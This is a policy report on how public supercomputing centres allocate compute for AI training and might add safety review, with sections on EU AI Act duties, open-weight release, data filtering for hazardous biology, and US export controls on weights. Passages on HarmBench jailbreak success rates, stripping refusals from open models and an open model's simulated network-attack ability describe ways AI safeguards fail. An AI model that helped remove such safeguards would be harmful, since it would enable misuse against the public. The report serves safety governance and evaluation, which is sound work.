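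The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It isn't clear what counts as a public university's turnover, but the maximum is at least €15 million. The Act lets each member state decide how far its own regulators may fine public bodies. That choice doesn't limit the Commission's power over general-purpose models, so the Commission might still fine a university that its national regulator couldn't. The Commission must keep any fine proportionate, and it would probably ask a cooperative university to correct its documents first.

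The first enforcement efforts have focused on companies. In October 2026, Euronews reported on a case involving Anthropic and OpenAI (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). In November, the Commission was questioning both companies about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). No enforcement action against a university or public computing center is publicly known.

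*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July but doesn't appear to have changed the research exclusion. It confirms the Commission's exclusive authority over general-purpose models and widens the AI Office's authority over systems built on them. If a university builds a chatbot on its own model, the AI Office will usually supervise both. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees AI systems that EU bodies use themselves, which would include any that EuroHPC JU operated.

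The amendments make two other changes that could affect university research. They postpone the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in education or medical devices, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. They also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, including some systems not designed for that purpose. Since December 2, 2026, a university that puts an image generator online has needed reasonable safeguards against such images if users could foreseeably produce them.

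Wernick and Meding had proposed giving public research institutions the same consideration as small businesses because both have few lawyers and administrators. The amendments extended several concessions for small businesses to mid-sized companies, but the recital explaining that change doesn't mention universities.

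## How computing time is granted, and whether safety is reviewed

Under the EU's AI Act, most of a university's duties begin when it publishes a model. Before then, a university that wants to train a model on a public supercomputer must win an allocation, a grant of time on the machine. Reviewers look closely at the science and at how efficiently the software runs. But in the largest US program, the application instructions and review questions do not cover how someone might misuse the finished model.

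### An INCITE proposal from start to finish

INCITE is the US Department of Energy's main program for giving scientists large amounts of computing time. It awards up to 60% of the available time on two supercomputers, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and Aurora at Argonne. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which operates Frontier, says researchers from universities, government laboratories and industry can apply (OLCF, 2026). Most of the remaining time goes to ALCC, a program tied more closely to the department's own mission, and the centers' directors give out about 10% themselves.

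Suppose a university team wants to train a language model for chemistry on Frontier. The team can be based in any country, with a few exceptions under export law, and its funding can come from anywhere. It would usually ask for a small startup allocation first, to measure how well its software runs there. INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* then calls for a narrative of up to 15 pages, performance data, biographies of the lead researchers and a table of milestones. The team estimates how many node-hours each milestone needs. A node-hour is one hour on one of Frontier's 9,856 nodes, which have four AMD chips each.

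Computing experts, including staff from both centers, then judge whether the software is ready, and panels of outside scientists judge the research. Each proposal gets one lead reviewer and two others (INCITE, 2024). Panel members answer questions about the problem's importance, the method, the team and the amount of time requested (INCITE, 2026). A reviewer could raise misuse under a question about the research's "broader impact", but its only example is the economic or strategic benefit to a business.

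A committee of managers from the two centers chooses the projects, and the Department of Energy must approve each one. INCITE received 142 proposals for 2026 and accepted 75 (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026, *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar*). Reviewers rated 88% of the proposals as meritorious, so about 50 meritorious proposals received no computing time. This scarcity gives the centers leverage, because a team that badly needs the time will probably accept conditions on it.

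Teams that win computing time must pass further checks before they can log in. According to OLCF's *New to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility?* (2021), the laboratory's export-control office first reviews the project, and the team's institution signs a user agreement. Users of some machines must also prove their identity to a notary before the center activates their login token. A flow chart from the National Center for Computational Sciences at Oak Ridge (NCCS, 2007) shows that an export-control review could already stop a project that scientists had approved.

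Once the work begins, the lead researcher reports on progress every quarter. OLCF stops accepting a project's jobs if a report is a month late and locks out all the project's users after three months. It can also take back hours from teams that use them too slowly. A project that runs for several years must apply for renewal each year, and INCITE has declined some renewals because the team had made too little progress or changed its plans. The project ends with a closeout report.

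### What the team must declare

The table combines INCITE's application rules with OLCF's policies and user agreements.

| Subject | What a Frontier team must declare or accept |
|---|---|
| Export control | Identify controlled software or data, and let the laboratory review the project |
| Weapons | Keep out information on "the design or development of nuclear, biological, or chemical weapons" |
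| Sensitive data | Identify proprietary or sensitive data, and keep out classified and personal data |
| Scope | Stay within the approved project, and report any change |
| Publication | Use "best efforts to publish the results", unless the work is proprietary |
| Misuse of the finished model | Nothing asked |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Nothing asked |
| Release of the weights | Nothing asked |

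The weapons rule comes closest to a rule on misuse, but it covers information on the machine. A chemistry model trained on published papers might contain no weapon designs and still help someone make a nerve agent. OLCF also holds lead researchers responsible for knowing whether their project generates prohibited information. A strict reader could apply that to a model that produces weapons instructions on request, though the researcher would have to test the model to know whether it does.

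The duty to report a change in scope is more promising. OLCF's *Principal Investigator's Agreement* (2024) requires this report so that the laboratory can reassess export-control concerns. The report could also prompt a safety review if, for example, the chemistry team decided to train a general-purpose model instead.

### EuroHPC's AI calls

EuroHPC JU is generally much faster. Its call for scientific AI projects is open to universities, research institutes, public authorities and companies in the EU and associated countries. EuroHPC JU (2025) set six application deadlines for 2026. After each deadline, applications go through a technical review and an expert peer review. Successful teams get access within a month and keep it for six months, according to a copy of the call on Granted AI.

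Reviewers judge applications on excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation, and EuroHPC JU makes awards in the order applications arrive. The call says it supports "ethical" AI, but none of the three criteria mentions misuse or model release. A reviewer could count poor safety planning against the quality of implementation, depending on the reviewer's judgment and the detailed terms that accompany the call. According to EuroHPC JU, users generally commit to acknowledging the computing time in their publications, helping at events that publicize results, and submitting a final report.

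EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* describes three routes for companies. "Playground" gives beginners and small firms access within two working days, first come, first served. "Fast Lane" offers medium-sized allocations, also without deadlines. "Large Scale" is for projects that need more than 50,000 GPU-hours, and an evaluation follows each of its two monthly deadlines. Companies that have won certain European Innovation Council awards pass automatically, without an evaluation, and get priority, according to slides from Adra (2025), a European association for AI, data and robotics.

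### Four other programs

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the US National Science Foundation, gives researchers time on machines that universities, federal laboratories and companies own. In September 2026, the foundation launched an operations center to widen access to computing power and other resources (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*). A safety question on NAIRR's application form could cover many host centers, but the centers would still need to agree on who would act on a worrying answer.

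The UK's AI Research Resource includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. The national research funder, UKRI (2026), is trying out distributed peer review, in which applicants review each other's proposals. It hopes that doing without outside panels will speed up decisions and draw on more expertise. Other AI researchers might notice a dangerous plan sooner than a general science panel would, but they are competing for the same resources, so a center should ask someone independent to check any safety objection they raise.

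It isn't publicly clear whether Empire AI asks applicants about misuse. New York exempts the consortium from its frontier AI law, so the application form is the simplest place for the state to require applicants to answer questions about misuse.

California can still design its access rules from scratch. A state law provides for a 14-member consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would preferably be within the University of California. The plan is due by January 1, 2027, and must recommend how to choose users and projects. The aim is AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", and the consortium must include representatives of groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. But the law doesn't require applicants to declare anything about safety, and it takes effect only if the state funds it.

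### What a host center can see

A host center knows who holds each account, how many chips a project uses and for how long. At the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, staff with administrator access can also open any file on the center's systems, and the center tells users that they have "no expectation of privacy". It could therefore inspect a team's training data or copy its unfinished model for testing. Having this access does not mean that staff routinely check files, and a few engineers could not read trillions of words of training text.

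A computing center can see a job's size more easily than its purpose. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. It is harder to tell safety research from work meant to make models more capable. Similarly, a job that trains a chemistry model can look much like one that trains a chatbot. To judge a job's purpose, the center relies mostly on the team's proposal and quarterly reports.

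No usage record shows what a model can do, so someone has to test it to find out.

### Allocation as a point of control

Public centers already have most of the procedures that a safety review would need. Oak Ridge, for instance, has fairly strict identity checks. Playground has only two working days to check a user, which is much less time than Oak Ridge has. Even a small allocation can be enough to remove the safeguards from an open model. Identity checks make it harder for an impostor to get computing time, but they don't show who will receive the model afterwards.

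A center could also require extra review above a certain amount of computing. INCITE already asks teams that want more than 2 million node-hours to justify the request in detail and discuss it with program staff. A Frontier node's four chips have a combined peak of about 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilization, 2 million node-hours would supply about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under half the EU threshold of 10^25. A review at that level would have covered a model trained with as much computing as Apertus, but not one like BLOOM. EuroHPC's threshold of 50,000 GPU-hours is much lower, at about 7 × 10^22 FLOP on JUPITER's chips. Reviewing every project above it would include many harmless ones.

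Neither figure works well for biology. Training a genetic-sequence model with 6 × 10^22 FLOP would take only about 27,000 node-hours on Frontier. INCITE steers most requests below a fifth of its average award to smaller programs, so the model's developers would probably apply to one of those. Under a better rule, programs would ask every applicant, however small the request, whether the training data includes material on dangerous pathogens.

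The center can also release computing time in stages, releasing more after the team has tested the model. INCITE's milestone table already ties node-hours to specific pieces of work, and its yearly renewals make later time depend on earlier results. Those results are scientific, so the center would need to add safety tests to the milestones.

Finally, an award could set conditions on release. The team might agree to publish its paper as usual but keep the weights private until the model had passed its final tests. That would probably satisfy OLCF's rule that results be published in a journal or conference paper. If the team broke the agreement, the center couldn't recall the weights, but it could refuse the team more computing time. OLCF already warns that people who misuse its machines can lose their allocations.

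### A staged award on Frontier

Suppose the chemistry team now plans a general-purpose model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 5.4 million node-hours on Frontier. Preparation, fine-tuning and testing bring the request to 6 million node-hours, about seven times the average award on Frontier and a sixth of all the time INCITE granted on the machine for 2026. The team would therefore need a very strong scientific case even without safety conditions.

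The center could divide the award like this:

| Stage | Total training compute by the end | Node-hours released | Before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Small trial models only | 300,000 | Agree on the tests, the results that would stop the run and who can stop it |
| First quarter of training | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.36 million | Test a saved copy and record its abilities as a baseline |
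| Next half | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.72 million | Repeat the tests just below the EU threshold, and check the security of the weights |
| Last quarter | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.36 million | Test the full base model |
| Fine-tuning and final tests | Slightly more | 260,000 | Decide whether and how to release the weights |

Tests on a half-trained model can miss abilities because the model hasn't yet learned to follow instructions well. The testers should first briefly fine-tune a copy, as a capable attacker might. If the team planned to publish the model in Europe, its duty to notify the European Commission could begin before the first stage, since the training plan already shows that the run will pass 10^25 FLOP.

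The training would take about 46 days on half of Frontier. Leaving those nodes idle for a week of tests would waste about 828,000 node-hours, roughly the size of an average award. If the team had reserved the nodes, those hours would come out of its allocation, because OLCF charges a project for all the time it reserves, according to its *Documents & Forms*. The team would use less of its allocation if it ended the reservation before each round of tests and let other projects use the nodes. It could also keep training during the tests, but then the model would be more capable by the time a bad result arrived.

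Oak Ridge's existing rules would interfere with holding back part of a project's hours. The center can take up to 30% of the remaining hours from an INCITE project that has used less than 10% of its award by May 1. If the team had used only its first 300,000 node-hours by then, it could lose about 1.7 million, more than it needs for the last quarter of training. To prevent this, the center would have to exempt the hours it was holding back.

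The other rule gives a team 30 days to retrieve its files after a project ends. If tests found that the model gave useful help with a pathogen, the center could stop the run, but the team could still download the latest copy and continue training elsewhere. The terms of a staged award must therefore establish in advance whether the center can withhold the weights after a failed test.

### Objections to safety review

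Scientists on allocation panels mostly lack the expertise to judge whether a model is dangerous. INCITE used 109 reviewers for 2026, chosen for their knowledge of fields such as chemistry and engineering. A separate panel on data and AI can assess some proposals, but its members aren't necessarily experts on biological weapons. This is a good reason to leave the safety decision to specialists. The science panels would only need to refer certain proposals to them, as Oak Ridge already does with export control. Finding enough specialists and deciding who runs the tests would be harder.

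Teams could also split a large request into smaller ones to avoid the extra review. Splitting a single award gains them little, because OLCF says the hours of any subprojects must add up to the original total. Splitting across programs is easier. INCITE doesn't track applications to other programs, and Tilde openly used separate machines in Finland and Germany for the same model. But each later part of a split run has to start from the weights the previous part produced, so centers could ask every team which model it is starting from and how much computing has already gone into it. A team could lie, but it would risk its access to the machine.

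A safety review would delay some programs more than others. INCITE closed its latest call on June 15, 2026, and planned to announce the awards in November, so a two-week safety review could run alongside the scientific review without delaying the awards. EuroHPC's two-day Playground service is too short for a two-week review. A few fixed questions would suit it better, with fuller review left to the Large Scale route. Because EuroHPC JU makes awards in the order applications arrive, it should also let a team keep its place in line while reviewers check its answers.

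The most difficult objection to a safety review is that officials could use it for political interference, because "safety" is broad enough to justify blocking almost any AI project. The Department of Energy can already refuse an INCITE project, and allocation programs have long reflected the government's priorities. In 2021, for example, ALCC's stated aims included "advancing the clean energy agenda". A safety review would give officials another reason to refuse a project, and outsiders would find that reason hard to dispute if the evidence were classified.

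Narrow written rules would reduce that risk. A center could list the harms that count, such as help with biological weapons, and give teams written reasons for any refusal. It would also need a better appeals process than INCITE's, which corrects procedural and clerical errors but doesn't reconsider a proposal's scientific merit. A team refused on safety grounds should be able to challenge the safety judgment before experts who work for neither the center nor the department.

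## Open science and the release of model weights

A staged award might require a team to keep its weights private until the final tests, which would conflict with the way many scientists like to work. Open science is the norm that researchers share their results and enough of the underlying material for others to check and reuse the work. A language model has five main parts that a team can share, and the team can publish some without the others.

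| Part | What outsiders can do with it | Where the expectation comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Learn the methods and results | Funders' rules |
| Code | Rerun or adapt the training | Mostly custom |
| Training data | See what the model learned from | Funders' data rules, with exceptions |
| Intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training) | Study how abilities develop | Custom |
| Final weights | Run, test and alter the model | Custom, unless the grant is for an open model |

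Since 2022, US policy has directed federal agencies to make the papers they fund, and the data needed to validate them, freely available on publication. The EU's main research program, Horizon Europe, has similar rules but lets researchers withhold data for good reasons, under the principle "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". Neither set of rules clearly requires the release of model weights, though a funder could argue that weights are data readers need to validate a paper. Some projects have stricter terms. EUROPA won its computing time in a competition to build an open model, so it has to release the weights.

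Conferences have done more than funders to shape the customs for sharing code. The AI conference NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and three other major conferences later adopted it (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*). The Association for Computing Machinery awards badges to papers whose code and data reviewers have examined, even if the code and data never become public.

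A company can publish a model's weights and still share little of the science behind it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, did not disclose the training data or methods when it launched its Kimi K3 model, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. It later published the weights under a restrictive license, as *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reported. A "fully open" model, by contrast, comes with its code and either its training data or the means to rebuild that data.

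### The case for openness and the case for limits

Openness lets other scientists check a result. Few groups could repeat a training run that took millions of chip-hours, but many can examine the data, compare checkpoints and test the final model. Safety researchers can also alter an open model and study its internals, which a company's chat service rarely allows.

Releasing model weights also gives taxpayers something they can use. Apertus, the Swiss model, had passed four million downloads a year after its launch (Ibrahim, 2026, *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). The Swiss AI Initiative, the program behind it, lists a fine-tuned version that translates documents in Ticino. An office that has downloaded the weights can keep using them if a foreign company raises its prices or closes its service. This argument is weaker if the public model is much worse than the alternatives,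 and Ibrahim found that weaknesses on key tasks still made Apertus less competitive. In the United States, publication can also take research outside export controls.

The main argument for limits is that a developer can't recall published weights or stop people from removing the safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute described the growing hacking ability of open models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institute had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

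An open model can trail the leading models by a wide margin and still be able to do harm. In July 2026 the institute and its US counterpart published tests of Kimi K3, which scored 32.2% on hacking ability, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 steps on average, while the best earlier open model completed 11 and the leading US models averaged 28.5. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended businesses by itself once someone directed it and gave it initial access, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

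### How the Swiss team released Apertus

Apertus is the largest test so far of how a public center handles these arguments. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which runs the Alps supercomputer. People from six other academic institutions contributed, and lawyers from Vischer advised the project. CSCS granted the computing time and its engineers helped tune the training run, so the host center was also part of the training team.

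The team released Apertus on September 2, 2025, in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each size has a base model and an "Instruct" model, which was trained further to answer questions. The team also released the training code, intermediate checkpoints, evaluation software and scripts for rebuilding the training data, all under permissive licenses. It did not train the base models to refuse harmful requests, so anyone who downloads one has no refusal training to remove.

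#### Rules for the training data

The data rules mostly protect authors and private individuals. Websites can use a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies' crawlers to stay away. Developers who respect these files usually apply the version in force when the crawler visited. The Swiss team instead took the January 2025 versions for up to two million of the largest web domains and removed everything they blocked, even from data collected as early as 2013. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. If a site had no such file, the team treated its text as usable.

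The team also replaced email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers with placeholders. To stop the model from reciting its sources, the team hid about 2% of the tokens from the learning process, which makes long passages hard to memorize. It tested this by planting passages from old books in the training data, some up to 128 times. Of 10,672 planted passages, the model closely reproduced 22, all from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible, which also appear across the web in slightly different forms.

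A toxicity filter described in *Apertus* removed the worst-scoring 5% of documents in each of nine languages. It screened for prejudice, violence and abuse, so it would not have caught a calmly written article on making a virus more infectious. The team also exempted two collections of educational web pages, where technical biology is more likely to appear. *Apertus* acknowledges that later safety training can't reliably keep dangerous knowledge out of reach in an open model and presents the data rules as a response, but none of the filters it describes targeted knowledge about weapons.

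#### Safety tests

Before the release, the team ran five standard tests covering social bias, toxic language and harmful requests. One of them, HarmBench, measures how often a model complies with requests for help with things like cybercrime or chemical weapons. Some requests are direct, and others use "jailbreaks", wording meant to get around a model's refusals.

The best comparison is OLMo 2 32B, a fully open model that the US nonprofit Ai2 released in March 2025. Training its 32 billion parameters on about 6 trillion tokens took roughly 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth as much as the larger Apertus model. The Swiss team ran the same tests on OLMo and several other models. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

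| Model | Openness | Direct requests | With jailbreaks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Fully open | 10.3 | 36.2 | 31.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Fully open | 9.7 | 25.1 | 22.5 |
| EuroLLM 22B (preview) | Fully open | 5.3 | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | Weights only | 24.7 | 41.6 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | Weights only | 13.1 | 10.1 | 10.6 |

Apertus and OLMo were about equally good at refusing direct harmful requests, but OLMo resisted jailbreaks better. The Swiss team that developed Apertus chose not to work on jailbreak resistance. It reasoned that anyone could undo such training in an open model, and that organizations offering Apertus to the public should add their own filters. That is sensible for those organizations, but someone who runs the model at home won't add a filter. The HarmBench scores are also a poor guide to the risk from such a user, because they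 measure the model's willingness to help, which a malicious user can change. A better test would measure what an open model can do once its refusals are removed.

The team also manually prompted the models on subjects including weapons, dual-use science, medical disinformation and propaganda in less common languages. It found room for improvement but nothing it thought justified delaying the release. These tests used the Instruct models with their refusals in place. For version 1.5, the team improved the method by testing copies with refusals removed.

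The other large gap is in the languages tested. Apertus was trained on text in 1,811 languages, but the multilingual safety test covered only 12. The team acknowledged this and told users to test the model further for their own purposes before deploying it. It also opened a public page for reporting dangerous or faulty answers, and these reports can help with the next version.

### Filtering hazardous material from training data

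If outsiders can undo safety training, a developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The researchers came from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

The filter had two stages. The first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a technical list, and about 92% of documents passed without being flagged. In the second, a small language model classified the flagged documents by whether they concerned biological threats. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document. The two-stage filter took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

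The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions about hazardous biology and about as well on everything else. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models further on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with the best safeguards added after training.

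A model trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, and no defense that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined methods. They measured knowledge with exam-style questions, which are only a proxy for the ability to help build a weapon. Their models also had only about a tenth as many parameters as the larger Apertus model. A much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology, and nobody has published a comparable experiment at that scale.

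Computing time would not be a serious obstacle for a public center. The study's filtering took 80 chips about a day and a half, or 2,900 chip-hours. At the same rate, filtering Apertus's 15 trillion tokens would have taken about 79,000 chip-hours, a little over 1% of the main training run's total. Filtering multilingual data would be harder, since the study's data was in English and a Swiss version of the filter would need to recognize hazardous biology in many other languages.

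#### Moonshot's attempt with hacking skills

Moonshot tried something similar on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with about 3 trillion parameters. The company noticed that the model was getting better at hacking during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in a later stage. The company removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

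Moonshot then compared versions on its own test, which asks a model to exploit recently discovered flaws in real software. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, and the version meant for open release is still far better at hacking than K3.

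Timing probably explains part of the difference from the biology study. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so the model kept whatever K3 had learned in pre-training. The subject also matters, because hazardous biology depends heavily on specialized facts, while a good programmer can work out how to break software, and a developer can't filter out programming without ruining the model. A public center should therefore expect more from filtering in biology than in cybersecurity.

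The two studies also show the value of open data. Outsiders can download the data and models from the biology study, including the unfiltered model, and repeat the comparison, but they can't repeat the comparison for K3.1 Pro because Moonshot hasn't published the version that scored 90.5%.

### Staged release and vetted access

In a staged release, a developer makes a model available gradually and watches for problems. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four versions between February and November, from 124 million parameters up to 1.5 billion. It reported no strong evidence of misuse during that period. The release showed that staging is workable, but it barely tested whether staging prevents harm, because GPT-2 was very weak by today's standards.

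Companies increasingly let people use a model before they publish its weights. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps on October 23, 2026, and promised to publish the weights by November 4. That gave outsiders at most 12 days to find problems while Moonshot could still withhold the weights. But people who use a model through an app can't test how it would behave after someone altered it. A public center could solve this by giving the weights to a few trusted testers before publishing them. This would also be easier for most centers than copying Moonshot, because they don't run a public chat service.

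Under vetted access, only approved researchers can obtain or use the weights. Sending out copies risks a leak. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to researchers who applied, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Keeping the weights on the center's machine and letting approved scientists run their experiments there is safer. Supercomputing centers are well suited to this because they already check identities, manage accounts and separate one project's files from another's.

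The same approach works for hazardous data. O'Brien and colleagues built their list of warning terms from a collection of biology papers that researchers must apply to download. A center that filtered its training data could publish its method and the text it kept, but share the rejected documents only with approved researchers, since publishing them would give anyone looking for hazardous biology a ready-made collection.

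Vetting requires somebody to judge the applications, and a scientist at a small or foreign university may wait longer or get refused for poor reasons. An approved researcher also can't build a public service on the model, so the public gets less for its money.

### Whether the norm demands open weights at frontier scale

The scientific case for releasing weights is stronger for larger models. Another laboratory can retrain a small model from the published data and code, but almost nobody could repeat a run of 10^25 FLOP, so without the weights, other scientists would have to take the results on trust. The potential for harm usually grows with scale too, so the models that scientists most need to examine may also be the most dangerous to publish.

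Some independent experts with full access are enough to check a result. Medical researchers let qualified colleagues examine patient records that they would never post online, and their work is still accepted as scientific. Open science does rule out publishing impressive results that no outsider can verify. But it doesn't require giving the weights to everyone, and access on the host center's machine would satisfy its main purpose.

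Open release also lets others reuse a model, which vetted access mostly prevents. Withholding a model like Apertus would be hard to justify, since stronger open models are available and doing so would protect almost nobody. A center should be more willing to withhold the weights of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, though the decision should depend on the test results. EU law changes at the same threshold, since its lighter duties for open-source models do not apply to models with systemic risk.

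Moonshot offers a different standard, which is that its open models shouldn't push hacking ability beyond what already exists. It says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Closed models are the wrong comparison, because a company can monitor and withdraw them. Other open models are a fairer benchmark. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash had scored 85.7% on the same test, so K3.1 Pro's weights would add little to what attackers could already download. Under any such standard, however, each developer can point to the last release, so the accepted level of ability keeps rising. A public center could avoid this by also naming abilities that it won't release, whatever others have done.

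### What to publish with a safety claim

A center that releases a model implicitly claims that the model is safe enough to release. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that claims like this often come with the least evidence, because companies report a score and withhold the test. They want authors to list every safety claim, state exactly what they tested, and normally publish the evidence. If publication would be dangerous, authors would show the evidence to a confidential panel of academics and government specialists. If even that were impossible, they could mention the result but not use it to justify a release.

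The proposal is for conference papers, but it would suit public centers well. For a general-purpose model, a center could publish:

- the exact version it tested, and whether the testers had removed its refusals
- the tests, scoring rules, languages and margins of error
- the result that would have stopped the release, which the center should set before testing
- who ran the tests, and whether they work for the center or the training team
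- what it withheld and why, and which outsiders have seen it

A center that relies on filtered data should also show that the filter worked. Training a large model twice would take too much compute, but the center could compare two small models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. At the size used in the biology study, each would take about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or some 16,000 chip-hours on the older chips. Together they would take about 0.5% of what Apertus used. The result might not hold for the full-size model, so the center would still have to test that one directly.

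Confidential review would be the hardest part to arrange. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest starting with a panel of five to seven people reviewing at most five papers per conference cycle. Five papers is far too few for the whole field, but only a handful of public projects are close to frontier scale. An attacker could learn something from the questions used to test whether a model can help with a biological weapon, so a center should keep those private. It can still publish the name of the reviewing body and its conclusion.

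## Export controls on chips, weights and foreign researchers

If a center keeps a model's weights private for safety reasons, they can become subject to US export law, which does not cover published weights. The law can apply even when the center shares the weights with a foreign student in the same building.

### How export control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of most "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover software, hardware such as chips, and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rules apply to nearly everything in the United States, to US-origin items anywhere in the world, and to some foreign products made with US technology.

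An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a license. The exporter first checks the Commerce Control List, which sets out the restrictions on each kind of item. Whether the item needs a license then depends on its destination, recipient and intended use. An item that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is designated EAR99 and can go to most countries without a license. It generally still needs one if it is going to an embargoed country, a weapons program or an organization on the Entity List, which names foreign bodies that BIS considers a security risk.

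Emailing a file to someone in Zurich is an export, and so is letting them download it. Section 734.13 of the EAR also covers a "deemed export", which means releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. This counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A conversation can be a release if it reveals the technology. US citizens, permanent residents and people with refugee or asylum status do not count as foreign persons.

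Deemed exports do not include object code, the form of a program that a computer runs directly. Model weights are hard to classify because a computer runs them much as it runs object code, but BIS classed them as technology in its only rule written specifically for them. If that classification is right, giving unpublished weights to a foreign student can be a deemed export.

### Published information and fundamental research

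Under section 734.7, unclassified technology or software is "published" once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example through a library, an open conference or a public website. The section also covers material that researchers send to co-authors, reviewers or others doing fundamental research, if they intend it to become public once a journal or conference accepts it. Some encryption software and certain files for making guns remain subject to the EAR even after publication.

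Section 734.8 defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share "broadly within the research community", and for which they have accepted no restrictions "for proprietary or national security reasons". Technology and software that come from such research are outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish them. This exclusion applies before publication, so a foreign student can help with an unfinished model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* adds that it applies even if no journal ever accepts the research.

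The exclusion covers what the research produces, but not controlled technology that someone gives the researchers to do the work. Otherwise a chipmaker could hand its secret designs to a foreign scientist simply by calling the project research.

| Part of a training project | Does the research exclusion cover it? |
|---|---|
| Weights, code and findings the team will publish | Yes |
| Weights the team has decided to keep private | No |
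| Chips and other hardware | No, because they are equipment |
| A chipmaker's confidential source code | No, because it is an input |
| Open-source software and public datasets | They don't need it, because they are already published |

The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* warns research staff that the fundamental research exclusion does not cover controlled equipment, research outside the United States or work with prohibited partners. The warning about research abroad is stricter than the EAR, whose definition of fundamental research has no geographic limit. But the separate US rules for military technology exempt only research at American institutions, so a university office that handles both sets of rules has reason to be cautious.

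### The control on model weights

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created the first US export control specifically for model weights. It applied to unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold that the state laws use. Open weights were exempt, as were the weights of closed models less powerful than the best open model.

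The control never had any practical effect. Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on May 13 BIS told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The formal rescission did not come until November 19, 2026, as part of a new rule that removed the entry for weights from the control list, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

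Unpublished weights of a general-purpose model are therefore probably EAR99 now. Those of a specialized biology model might not be, because the control list covers technology for producing certain pathogens and toxins, and a regulator might argue that a model able to supply instructions for producing them contains that technology. No court is known to have considered this argument.

#### The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic

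The Commerce Department, which oversees BIS, has also restricted individual models. On June 12, 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic announced that it had received an export control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to them. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access* (2026) reports that, according to the company, the directive gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic then disabled both models.

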